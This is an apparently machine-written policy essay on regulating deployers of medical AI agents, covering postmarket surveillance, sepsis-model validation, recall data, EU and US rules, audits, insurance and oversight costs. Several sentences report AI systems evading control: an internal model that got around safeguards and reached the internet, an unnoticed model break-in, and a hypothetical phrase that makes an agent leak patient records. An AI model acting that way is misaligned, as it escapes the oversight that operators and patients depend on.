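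The FDA could tell hospitals in 2017 which drug to stock because doctors had already seen the reaction in trials and found a treatment. A new AI model's worst fault may be one that nobody has looked for, as sycophancy was for OpenAI. Rollback is the closest thing to a general remedy, since the group can use it without knowing the cause of the fault. But it doesn't help if the earlier version has the same weakness. If someone discovers a phrase that makes the agent reveal other patients' records, and the phrase works on every version the group has kept, the group has to stop using the agent until the developer fixes it, which could take weeks.

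For this reason, a regulator should keep the requirement for a working manual fallback longer than any other. It could stop certifying rollback sooner, for example, because certification would add little if suppliers began to offer a tested rollback as a standard feature and several years of drills showed that nearly all clinics restored a safe version within three hours. CMS's proposal for heart valves was similarly selective, dropping the hospital minimums but keeping the requirement for on-site surgery.

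The regulator could also first lift a condition in some randomly chosen regions while continuing the same drills everywhere. The FDA couldn't make this comparison for its CAR T requirement because it ended the requirement nationwide on one day. If clinics with and without the condition brought planted faults under control equally fast a year later, the regulator could drop the condition for all of them. The regulator would have to repeat the comparison when suppliers introduced a very different kind of agent.

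## Surveillance of medical AI after it is sold

A regulator that certifies a deployer needs a way to find out later if the deployer is failing. For medical devices, the American regulator, the FDA, relies on *postmarket surveillance*, the collection and review of evidence about a product's safety after it goes on sale. The FDA built this system for products such as stents and hip implants, but by August 2024 it had also authorised 950 devices with AI functions.

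### From the bedside to a recall

The FDA learns of most faults through adverse-event reports, which go into a public database called MAUDE. A manufacturer must report when its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or when it malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. It usually has 30 days, or 5 working days if the danger requires urgent action. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. Physicians' offices do not have to report, so a business like the clinic group might be exempt.

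The FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a device that is already on sale, usually one whose failure could do serious harm. Manufacturers normally recall faulty devices voluntarily. A recall often means correcting the device where it is, for example with a software patch, rather than removing it. For AI devices, a manufacturer can agree on a *predetermined change control plan* with the FDA. *From scanner to scalpel* (2026) explains that the plan specifies certain future changes to the device and how the manufacturer will test them.

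*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 report that illustrates how much has to go right for surveillance to work. A patient had a negative result from a HeartFlow Analysis, which uses a heart scan to estimate whether narrowed arteries are restricting blood flow. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong. Doctors urgently referred the patient for a procedure to examine the heart from inside. HeartFlow reported an injury to the FDA, investigated, and concluded that an analyst had made a mistake and that the software had worked properly.

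This report could have been lost at several points. If the patient had gone to a different hospital, the staff there might not have known about the first result. The doctors could have assumed that the disease had worsened since the first scan. Even if they suspected the analysis, someone still had to tell HeartFlow, which then had to decide that the event met the legal definition. FDA staff would then have had to notice the report among many others and connect it with similar ones before they had grounds to press for a recall. Babic and colleagues mention no recall in this case, and one analyst's mistake would hardly justify one.

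They consider "injury" the wrong label because the device did not cause the harm. That seems too strict, since the FDA's rule lists user error among the possible causes of a reportable event. Reports like this one, about how people and software work together, are also especially relevant to a rule that makes deployment depend on the deployer's capacity for oversight.

### Faults without a breakdown

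Many faults in medical AI are visible only across a group of patients, whereas a broken hip implant is obvious to the patient and the surgeon. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease when only 30 of them have it. No single result proves the device wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease may still be healthy. Someone has to compare all 100 predictions with the outcomes to see that the figure should have been about 30%.

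Performance can also change while the software stays the same. In *covariate shift*, the mix of patients changes, as when a tool developed on younger men is used on older men. In *concept drift*, the relationship between patients' characteristics and their illness changes. Neither counts as an adverse event, so the database has no place to record either. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUROC varied between 0.66 and 0.74 during its first 19 weeks in use. The AUROC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUROC of 1.

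Staff may not connect a missed diagnosis with software, because doctors also miss diagnoses without it. If a tool is merely useless, staff will probably ignore it without telling anyone. The manufacturer may know what its device predicted but not what happened to the patient, and without outcomes it cannot calculate an error rate.

### The Epic sepsis model

A tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment, had a fault of this kind for years. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, provided the tool with its record software. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), hundreds of hospitals were using it before anyone independent had evaluated it.

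In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, about 6.6% of which involved sepsis. They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. These rates imply that it flagged roughly 7,000 stays, of which about 840 involved sepsis, and missed about 1,700 sepsis cases.

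Clinicians had not recognised the problem because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. A false alarm could look like ordinary caution, and a missed case could look like sepsis that nobody could have predicted. An adverse-event report about a single patient would not have shown that the AUROC was 0.63. The Michigan researchers found this because they had the outcomes for every patient and the skills to analyse them.

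Later studies confirmed the result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. One of these studies covered nine hospitals in the same network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. A good result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence of how the tool would perform at another, even within the same network.

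Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. The main change, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), is that the new version is trained on each hospital's data, while the first used the same fixed formula everywhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (February 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That looks like a large improvement, although such figures depend partly on how researchers define sepsis. The new version still produced many false alarms, and its performance varied considerably between institutions, so the study recommends that every hospital run its own test. Local training makes this more important because each hospital now has a slightly different model that nobody else has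 tested.

### Reports and recalls of AI devices

Babic and colleagues searched for adverse-event reports on 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023, and found 943 reports. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a glucose meter with an app, account for 594 of them, or 63%. The researchers also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports. This conflicts with their own breakdown by device type, in which the four most common types account for 82%, but the reports are heavily concentrated either way.

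The two products with the most reports are not necessarily the most dangerous. Their makers may be unusually diligent about reporting, and the database does not record how often anyone uses a device, so nobody can calculate a rate of reports per use. A platform that lets staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people, which could be fatal if it happened again.

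The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. Two were classified as deaths, but neither account suggested that the device was responsible.

Recalls provide a check on the reports, because a recall means somebody found a fault. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices until August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days on the market. The researchers searched for earlier signs of trouble in MAUDE and in the safety notices manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. They found none for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

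About half of the known faults had no matching report in the records meant to reveal them. The researchers may have missed some reports because they searched by device and manufacturer name, and a report could have used a different name. But the share of faults with no report before the recall could also be higher, because they counted reports from any time up to August 2024, and some reports on the other 21 devices may have arrived only after the recall. Across the whole sample, only 52 of the 903 devices had any matching report in MAUDE.

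Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. This route does not require the manufacturer to test the device on patients before clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance.

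Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which 7.8% of devices with no clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. But in their full statistical model, the separate effect of missing studies was small and uncertain. Together, the two papers make a reasonable case for more testing before sale, but they cannot measure undiscovered faults. For example, both might miss a device whose performance declined gradually in its fourth year.

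The same doubt applies to another finding by Lee and colleagues. Companies listed on the stock market made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But listed companies may have more customers and larger safety departments, and so discover more of their faults. Recall figures alone therefore don't establish that these companies make more mistakes.

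### How many hospitals test their own models

If reports miss most of these faults, much depends on whether hospitals test the models themselves, as the Michigan researchers did. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models, software that estimates such things as a patient's risk of falling ill or missing an appointment. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*).

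The 2024 survey also asked about monitoring after a model goes into use. The table shows the share of hospitals with predictive AI in use that did each kind of check on most or all of their models. The figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Critical access hospitals are very small and mostly remote.

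| Hospitals | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |

The gap is widening. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that tested accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among those in larger systems and fell from 44% to 41% among independent ones. Independent hospitals are also much less likely to use predictive AI at all (37% compared with 86%). Nong attributes the divide largely to money and expertise. Richer hospitals can build models for their own patients and test them, while poorer ones buy products designed for patients who may be quite different from their own.

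These figures probably make the hospitals look better than they are. The hospitals reported the figures themselves, and only about half of those invited replied. Another 15% of respondents did not know how many of their models anyone had tested for accuracy. The survey also let hospitals count tests on data from their whole health system. A hospital where the sepsis model scored 0.54 could have answered "yes" based on a test that combined its patients' data with data from a sister hospital where the model scored 0.72.

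*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 47% of the hospitals using predictive models did all three checks on most of them, while 33% did none on most of them. Of the second group, 28% had already added generative AI to their health record systems.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that the share of hospitals with generative AI in their record systems rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Counting tools outside the record system, the 2025 share was 77%. That year, 42% of hospitals used AI to write messages to patients and 32% had a chatbot for patients, so the clinic group's agent is no longer unusual. Critical access hospitals were less likely than others to use predictive AI, but for generative AI the difference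 was not statistically significant. The survey did not measure whether hospitals test these tools. Since few small hospitals check their predictive models, many of them are probably using text-writing AI that they have no established way to evaluate.

### The FDA's position

The FDA has moved towards continuous monitoring, but mostly through recommendations to manufacturers. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) reports that the agency's 2025 draft guidance advises them to have a plan for detecting and responding to changes in performance after sale. Existing duties to report injuries and malfunctions remain. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the agency first considered a new regulatory route for algorithms that keep learning, then turned to detailed recommendations covering a product's whole life.

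On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, with comments due by 1 December. *Request for Comments* (Newberger, 2025) quotes the agency's interest in "identifying and managing performance drift", including ways to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs. By late 2025, the FDA was convinced that manufacturers should monitor their devices but was still collecting ideas on how to do it. In October 2026, the review that cited the COVID-19 tool still listed postmarket monitoring among four critical gaps in American regulation.

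None of this surveillance covers how the hospital itself performs. The EU's AI Act gives some deployers monitoring duties of their own, but the nearest American equivalent is a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI, which the Joint Commission, a hospital accreditor, launched in June 2026. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the certification's standards include monitoring and validating safety performance. Hospitals that already test their models have the most reason to apply, so the certification may have little effect on the others.

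### What a low count means

A regulator could replace much of a capacity gate with surveillance only if bad deployers reported their incidents at least as reliably as good ones. The regulator would then admit every deployer and act against those with many incidents. But bad deployers probably report less reliably, because an organisation cannot report errors it does not detect.

Suppose two clinic groups use the same agent for a month. Group A's agent works normally, but Group B's has the medication-list fault throughout, and almost nobody there checks its answers. The reporting rates in this example are invented.

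| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in 30 days | 60 | 600 |
| Share that staff recognise and report | 1 in 6 | 1 in 100 |
| Reports to the regulator | 10 | 6 |

Group B appears safer although its agent has made ten times as many serious errors. If the regulator penalised high counts of reported errors, it would penalise Group A and give both groups a reason to look less carefully. The FDA cited stable reports when it ended certification for CAR T hospitals, but it had less reason to worry about missed cases because a seizure or a dangerously high fever is hard to overlook.

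Planted errors can help resolve the ambiguity. Suppose an assessor plants 60 known errors in each group's messages and counts how many each group reports. Group A would report about 10, which confirms that it reports roughly one error in six and that its 10 real reports represent about 60 errors. Group B might well report none. By the rule of three, its reporting rate is then probably below 5%, so its 6 real reports represent at least about 120 errors. The assessor cannot tell whether the true number is 120 or 600, but knows that Group B's low count is not evidence of safety.

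A regulator could also treat a month without error reports from a busy deployer as a reason to inspect it. Even with a healthy agent, a group that reported one in six of its serious errors would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of reporting none in a month. This works only if the regulator knows roughly how often a healthy agent errs, which it would have to learn from the developer's tests or from deployers that check the agent's answers well.

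### Shared registries and monitoring by the supplier

Several proposals would make detection less dependent on each deployer. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (2024) proposes borrowing methods from drug safety, where researchers study a medicine in large groups of ordinary patients after its approval. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report quarterly on changes to their training data and to the conditions in which customers use a device. They also favour labels that describe the patients on whom the manufacturer tested the device. Quarterly reports suit a scanner better than the clinic's agent, because a supplier that updates the agent every ten weeks could release and replace a faulty version between two reports.

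A shared registry would detect a faulty update faster than a single clinic group could. Suppose 100 groups receive the same faulty update, and the nurses in each group check a sample of answers and recognise a serious error about every 100 hours. Together the groups would find about one error an hour, compared with one every ten hours when the agent is working normally. Within a day the registry would have roughly 24 confirmed errors instead of the usual two or three, and could warn all 100 groups.

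A registry is much weaker at detecting local faults. If the link to the medication lists failed at only one of the 100 groups, the total number of errors would rise by 9%, which could easily pass for chance. To find the fault, the registry would have to examine each group separately, with only that group's few reports to work from. It would also depend on its members to check honestly, so it would need its own planted errors. A registry would therefore complement a test of each deployer but could not replace it.

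The supplier of a hosted agent is better placed to find some local faults, because it can see the agent's inputs and outputs at every customer. For example, it could see a jump in failed attempts to fetch medication lists at one clinic within minutes. But it cannot see which patients later went to hospital, so the clinic would need to send back outcomes while protecting patients' privacy. The clinic would also need someone available to take the supplier's calls at any hour.

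A supplier has a commercial interest in good results, so an outsider should check them. Patel and colleagues could combine several studies for five Epic tools, and for three of these, Epic's published performance was clearly better than independent researchers found. Epic tested its models at only a few hospitals, and models often do worse elsewhere, so the gap does not imply dishonesty. But a regulator that relied on Epic's figures for the sepsis model would have been wrong about most of the hospitals researchers later studied.

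Shared testing could matter most to independent hospitals, which a strict capacity requirement might otherwise exclude. Nong wants policymakers to ensure that every hospital can evaluate the models it uses. A small hospital could be allowed to meet the requirement with an evaluation by a registry, a university or a larger neighbouring hospital, provided the model was tested on the small hospital's own patients. It would still need someone with the time to read the results and the authority to switch the model off, but it would not need its own statisticians.

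## Who would check the deployer, and what it would cost

A university or a larger hospital nearby can test a small hospital's model, but someone still has to decide whether the small hospital is fit to use it. That could be the AI supplier, a regulator, an outside body such as an auditor or insurer, or the hospital itself.

| Who checks | What they can see | Incentive | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
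| Supplier | Inputs and outputs at every customer, if it hosts the model | Loses revenue by refusing, but fears a scandal | Cuts off access |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand or inspect | Takes the blame for disasters and for delays | Fines, or a ban on use |
| Auditor, accreditor or insurer | Records, staff and drills; an insurer also sees claims | An auditor wants to keep its client, while an insurer wants fewer claims | Withholds a certificate or cover |
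| Deployer | Everything it chooses to look for | Keeps the savings from AI and bears only part of the harm | Switches the system off |

### What suppliers ask of their customers

AI companies already check some customers, mostly in cybersecurity, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and by June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announces about 150 further members, each of which had to meet security requirements before using the model. Anthropic estimates that, for most members, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

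Anthropic has since opened applications to ordinary security teams. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access. Applicants identify themselves, describe their security work and attest that they have the security controls for their tier. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. It considers whether it can confirm the applicant's identity, which laws they operate under and whether they might pass the capabilities on. For the highest tier, Anthropic reviews every new organisation in depth together with the US government. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access later.

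OpenAI has a similar scheme, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber. On the form under the scheme's new name, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks applicants for identification and their professional purpose. The earlier terms, printed in English on an Albanian page, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, restrict customers to approved defensive work and require them to report suspected misuse immediately. OpenAI may suspend a customer without a refund. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have needed a passkey tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

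These requirements mostly establish who the customer is and what it wants, or keep thieves out of its account. Members of Anthropic's lowest tier, for example, have until 15 December 2026 to adopt logins that resist phishing. The programmes have far fewer requirements for oversight. OpenAI's terms do not mention rollback or staff for monitoring. Anthropic accepts individuals in its lowest tier, although one person cannot keep watch day and night.

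Anthropic retains customers' data and, by default, has people review what its automated checks flag. Firms that want to use the model on their own customers' systems must also make six security commitments and name a company officer who signs off on them. This requirement comes closer to testing a firm's oversight, because it makes a particular person answerable.

The clinic's supplier could quite easily go further by planting test errors in the agent's answers from its own computers, and by phoning the night nurse and timing how long it takes until the agent stops. But the supplier earns money only from customers that pass its checks. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2 (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). If the clinic's supplier charged the same, and the agent read 5,000 tokens and wrote 500 for each message,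 the clinic group would pay $219,000 a year. The supplier would lose that revenue, perhaps to a competitor, if it refused the group. It might risk little by accepting, since injured patients would probably sue the clinic first.

Suppliers turn customers away when they fear a large, public disaster, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos Preview to 50 organisations. A few dozen wrong answers at a clinic would threaten a supplier much less. OpenAI's cybersecurity terms make most customers cover third parties' losses from prohibited use, without the usual limit on liability. That gives customers a reason to be careful but may give OpenAI less reason to examine them.

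Governments can also order a supplier to cut off access. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, and later allowed it to restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. Such an order works quickly, but it affects careful and careless customers alike, and any clinic that relied on Fable 5 would have needed its manual fallback immediately. For ordinary deployments, a regulator could borrow from the CAR T programme by setting the test itself and penalising suppliers that sell to clinics without a certificate.

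### What EU law asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act places duties on organisations that use "high-risk" AI as well as on those that build it. Systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness are examples. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duties:

- It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- It must monitor the system, following the provider's instructions.
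- It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.
- If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.
- It must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider.

This list covers much of what a capacity gate would test, including the authority to act, but it sets no levels. For example, the article does not specify how many nurses should watch 10,000 messages a day or how fast they must stop a fault. It also does not require a tested rollback, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff.

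Deployers have to show very little of this before they start. An employer must tell its workers before it uses a high-risk system on them, and a public body may not use a system that is missing from the EU's register. Article 27 of the Act comes closest to making deployment depend on capacity for oversight. It requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers to assess the effect on people's rights before first use. The assessment must describe their human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must notify the authority of the results, but they do not have to wait for its approval.

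Evidence can easily become a formality under such rules. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that teams asked about human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart may show that the clinic has a night nurse, but not whether the nurse is allowed to switch off the agent.

After selling a high-risk system, providers must also collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its life, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Some of that data comes from deployers, so a provider whose customers do not look for errors will know less about its own product.

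The deployers' duties were due to apply from August 2026 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2028 date would probably apply to the clinic's agent if EU law treated it as a medical device that needs outside assessment. If the agent did not count as high-risk, Article 26 would not cover it.

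Systems already on the market or in use before the new dates fall under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that starts ranking applicants with AI in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. If its supplier releases an update every ten weeks, how long it stays outside will depend largely on which updates count as significant design changes.

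The EU explained that technical standards and national preparations were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff, so organisations must now support AI literacy rather than try to ensure a sufficient level of it. But it also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the duties in Article 26. The Commission could use them to explain what adequate monitoring looks like, with examples of drills and response times.

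Standard Intelligence, a vendor's compliance guide, puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two applies, and the July regulation extends this limit to somewhat larger firms. A clinic group covered by this limit with a turnover of €100 million would risk at most €3 million. That is enough to concern managers, but without an approval before use, the authority may not learn of weak oversight until patients have been harmed.

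### American rules for developers

American rules on advanced AI in late 2026 mostly address developers. California's Senate Bill 53 lets developers design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence for it and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The California law covers deployment inside a company when the developer is also the deployer. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their own use of a model and regularly send summaries of their assessments to the state.

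Federal policy relies on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed under the accord to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes going further with a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. These measures would apply to the company that built the clinic's agent, but not to the clinic.

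California has one rule, AB 3030, that would apply directly to the clinic group. Since 2025, it has required clinics that use generative AI for messages about a patient's health to disclose this and explain how to reach a human. A message is exempt if a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The law helps patients judge an answer, but a clinic can comply without ever looking for faults. The exemption might even encourage nurses to approve messages quickly, which makes them more likely to miss errors.

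### Auditors, accreditors and insurers

An outside assessor can visit the clinic, watch a drill and speak to the night nurse. Auditors can already use ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, to certify how an organisation manages AI. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and internal audits. Good procedures probably help, but the standard sets no time limit for a clinic to stop a faulty agent.

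The client usually chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor may lose business. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution. AI audits could work the same way, although measuring a detection rate takes more skill than measuring smoke from a chimney.

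Healthcare accreditation shows how much the effect of a check depends on the penalty attached to it. Medicare accepts the Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets its conditions for payment, so losing accreditation puts that payment at risk. A hospital that never applies for the Joint Commission's voluntary AI certificate can carry on as before. If the Joint Commission moved a few drills from the AI certificate into ordinary accreditation, many more hospitals would have to take them seriously, and inspectors could check them during existing visits.

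Insurers have a direct financial interest in how quickly a clinic group contains a fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 20 serious errors leads to a claim and that the average claim costs $500,000. A group that contains a bad fault in 2 days makes 36 excess errors, which cost its insurer $900,000. A group that takes 20 days makes 360, which cost $9 million. If each group has one such fault every ten years, the insurer would expect to pay $90,000 a year for the fast group and $900,000 for the slow one. It could pay for several drills a year to tell the two apart and still profit.

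This works only if patients discover that the agent was wrong and make a claim. An insurer would also worry about one bad update reaching 100 clinic groups, which would cost it $90 million even if every group contained the fault in 2 days. The market is new. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced cover for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, provided Armilla has assessed the tool first. Since January 2026, American insurers have also had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, and an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect how anyone uses it.

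### When the developer checks itself

AI companies are often the first to deploy their own models. Unlike a clinic, they hold the complete logs, employ experts on the models and can switch them off immediately. They also gain a great deal from using the models, especially to speed up their own research.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced an experimental limit on such use. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better AI models.

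Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei recommends that a law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which by the same estimate would delay full automation by about two months. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the difference between the two waits as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. Anthropic may lengthen the 14-day wait over time.

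The 14-day delay has some value, and it lets the company practise holding a model back. But it is a weak check on oversight. Staff can use the time to study the model, but the delay does not by itself require them to show that they could detect and stop its misbehaviour. Anthropic also decides which models count and how long to wait, while its competitors continue. Nobody at the company noticed a model's break-in from January until August, which suggests that two weeks may be too short to discover a problem.

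Voluntary delays can still do some good. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission. But both companies decided for themselves when to stop, and both have acknowledged that slowing down makes them lose ground to competitors.

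Amodei accepts the need for outside checks. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him admitting that in Anthropic's own safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit, assess its models and safety practices. Such evaluators may learn a great deal, but they need someone who can act on what they find. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model. Lifland expects bitter disputes over these decisions but still prefers this arrangement to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

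### The cost for small organisations

Much of the cost of oversight does not depend on how much an organisation uses its AI system. If a nurse costs $60 an hour, including overheads, and a capacity gate requires one nurse to watch the agent at all times, this oversight costs $525,600 a year.

| | Messages a day | Cost of the watch per message |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic group | 10,000 | $0.14 |
| A small practice | 200 | $7.20 |

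A nurse who takes 4 minutes to answer a message by hand costs $4 per message, so the small practice would do better without the agent, while the clinic group could easily afford the watch. If the practice ran the agent only during the eight hours a day when a nurse was already there, the extra cost might be small, but patients would no longer get answers at night. Fifty small practices could also share one watch for 14 cents a message, provided the shared nurse had the authority to switch off the agent at any of them.

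A regulator could also lower its demands for small organisations, as the EU has done with fines. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the July regulation simplifies documentation for them too. Less paperwork is a saving and probably safe, but less monitoring is harder to justify, because a patient of a small practice is no less vulnerable to a wrong answer. Still, the practice handles fewer messages, so a fault there does less damage each day. At 200 messages a day, the fault in the running example adds one serious error about every three days, so the small practice could take 50 times as long as the clinic group to contain it and the total harm would be the same.

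Public bodies may be just as short of resources. Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026) describes local government IT teams with ageing systems, few staff and unreliable funding for incident response, and reports that Anthropic has offered $15 million to help states with cybersecurity. Split evenly between 50 states, this is $300,000 each, less than a year of the nurse's watch would cost. The offer consists of credits, training and support, so it does not pay for permanent staff. Anthropic is also offering $35 million in credits to groups that secure open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A supplier's credits also bring it future customers, so a regulator that wants small clinics to qualify should fund shared monitoring itself.

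Barring an organisation from deploying an AI agent also harms the people that organisation serves, as rural patients found with CAR T therapy. The benefit of requiring oversight capacity has to outweigh the help patients would have received from an agent that worked properly.

### Advantages for large companies

A capacity gate is likely to favour large deployers, because they can spread the cost of compliance over more users. If suppliers run the gate, they also gain power over deployers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that selective access is making AI companies a new centre of power, because they help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. Security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also need access to models.

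Some of those firms compete with the supplier. In October 2026 Anthropic was not yet accepting applications from companies that wanted to build customer products, such as code scanners, on the models in its verification programme. Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has a good safety reason for caution, since it cannot verify the users of another company's product as easily as its own. But a rival scanner maker still needs a competitor's permission and has no neutral body to appeal to.

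A regulator could publish the criteria and hear appeals, so that a refusal would need a reason. It could also accept any arrangement that passes the drill, such as a shared night team, instead of requiring a department that only a large hospital could afford. Large hospitals would still have some advantage, because experienced compliance staff are useful under any rule.

### Staged readiness and scarce assessors

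Organisations behave better when inspectors are present. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection with those admitted in the weeks before and after. Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks. The difference was small and disappeared when the inspectors left. Because the inspections were unannounced, staff probably changed their behaviour once they knew inspectors were there.

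A telephone drill at 3 a.m. gives the clinic group less opportunity to do this, because the nurse does not know that the caller is an assessor. One drill is still poor evidence. If the group has a competent nurse on duty only 70% of nights, it has a 70% chance of passing one drill on a random night, a 17% chance of passing five, and a 4% chance of passing nine. The assessor therefore learns more from frequent short drills than from one long visit.

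Even so, there may not be enough assessors. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. If 200,000 organisations each needed five days of an assessor's time a year, the work would require about 4,500 full-time assessors. Finding and training them would probably be hard, judging by the EU's late preparations and the many NHS tools without a safety case. Ziosi likewise recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation, even though its law covers only a few developers.

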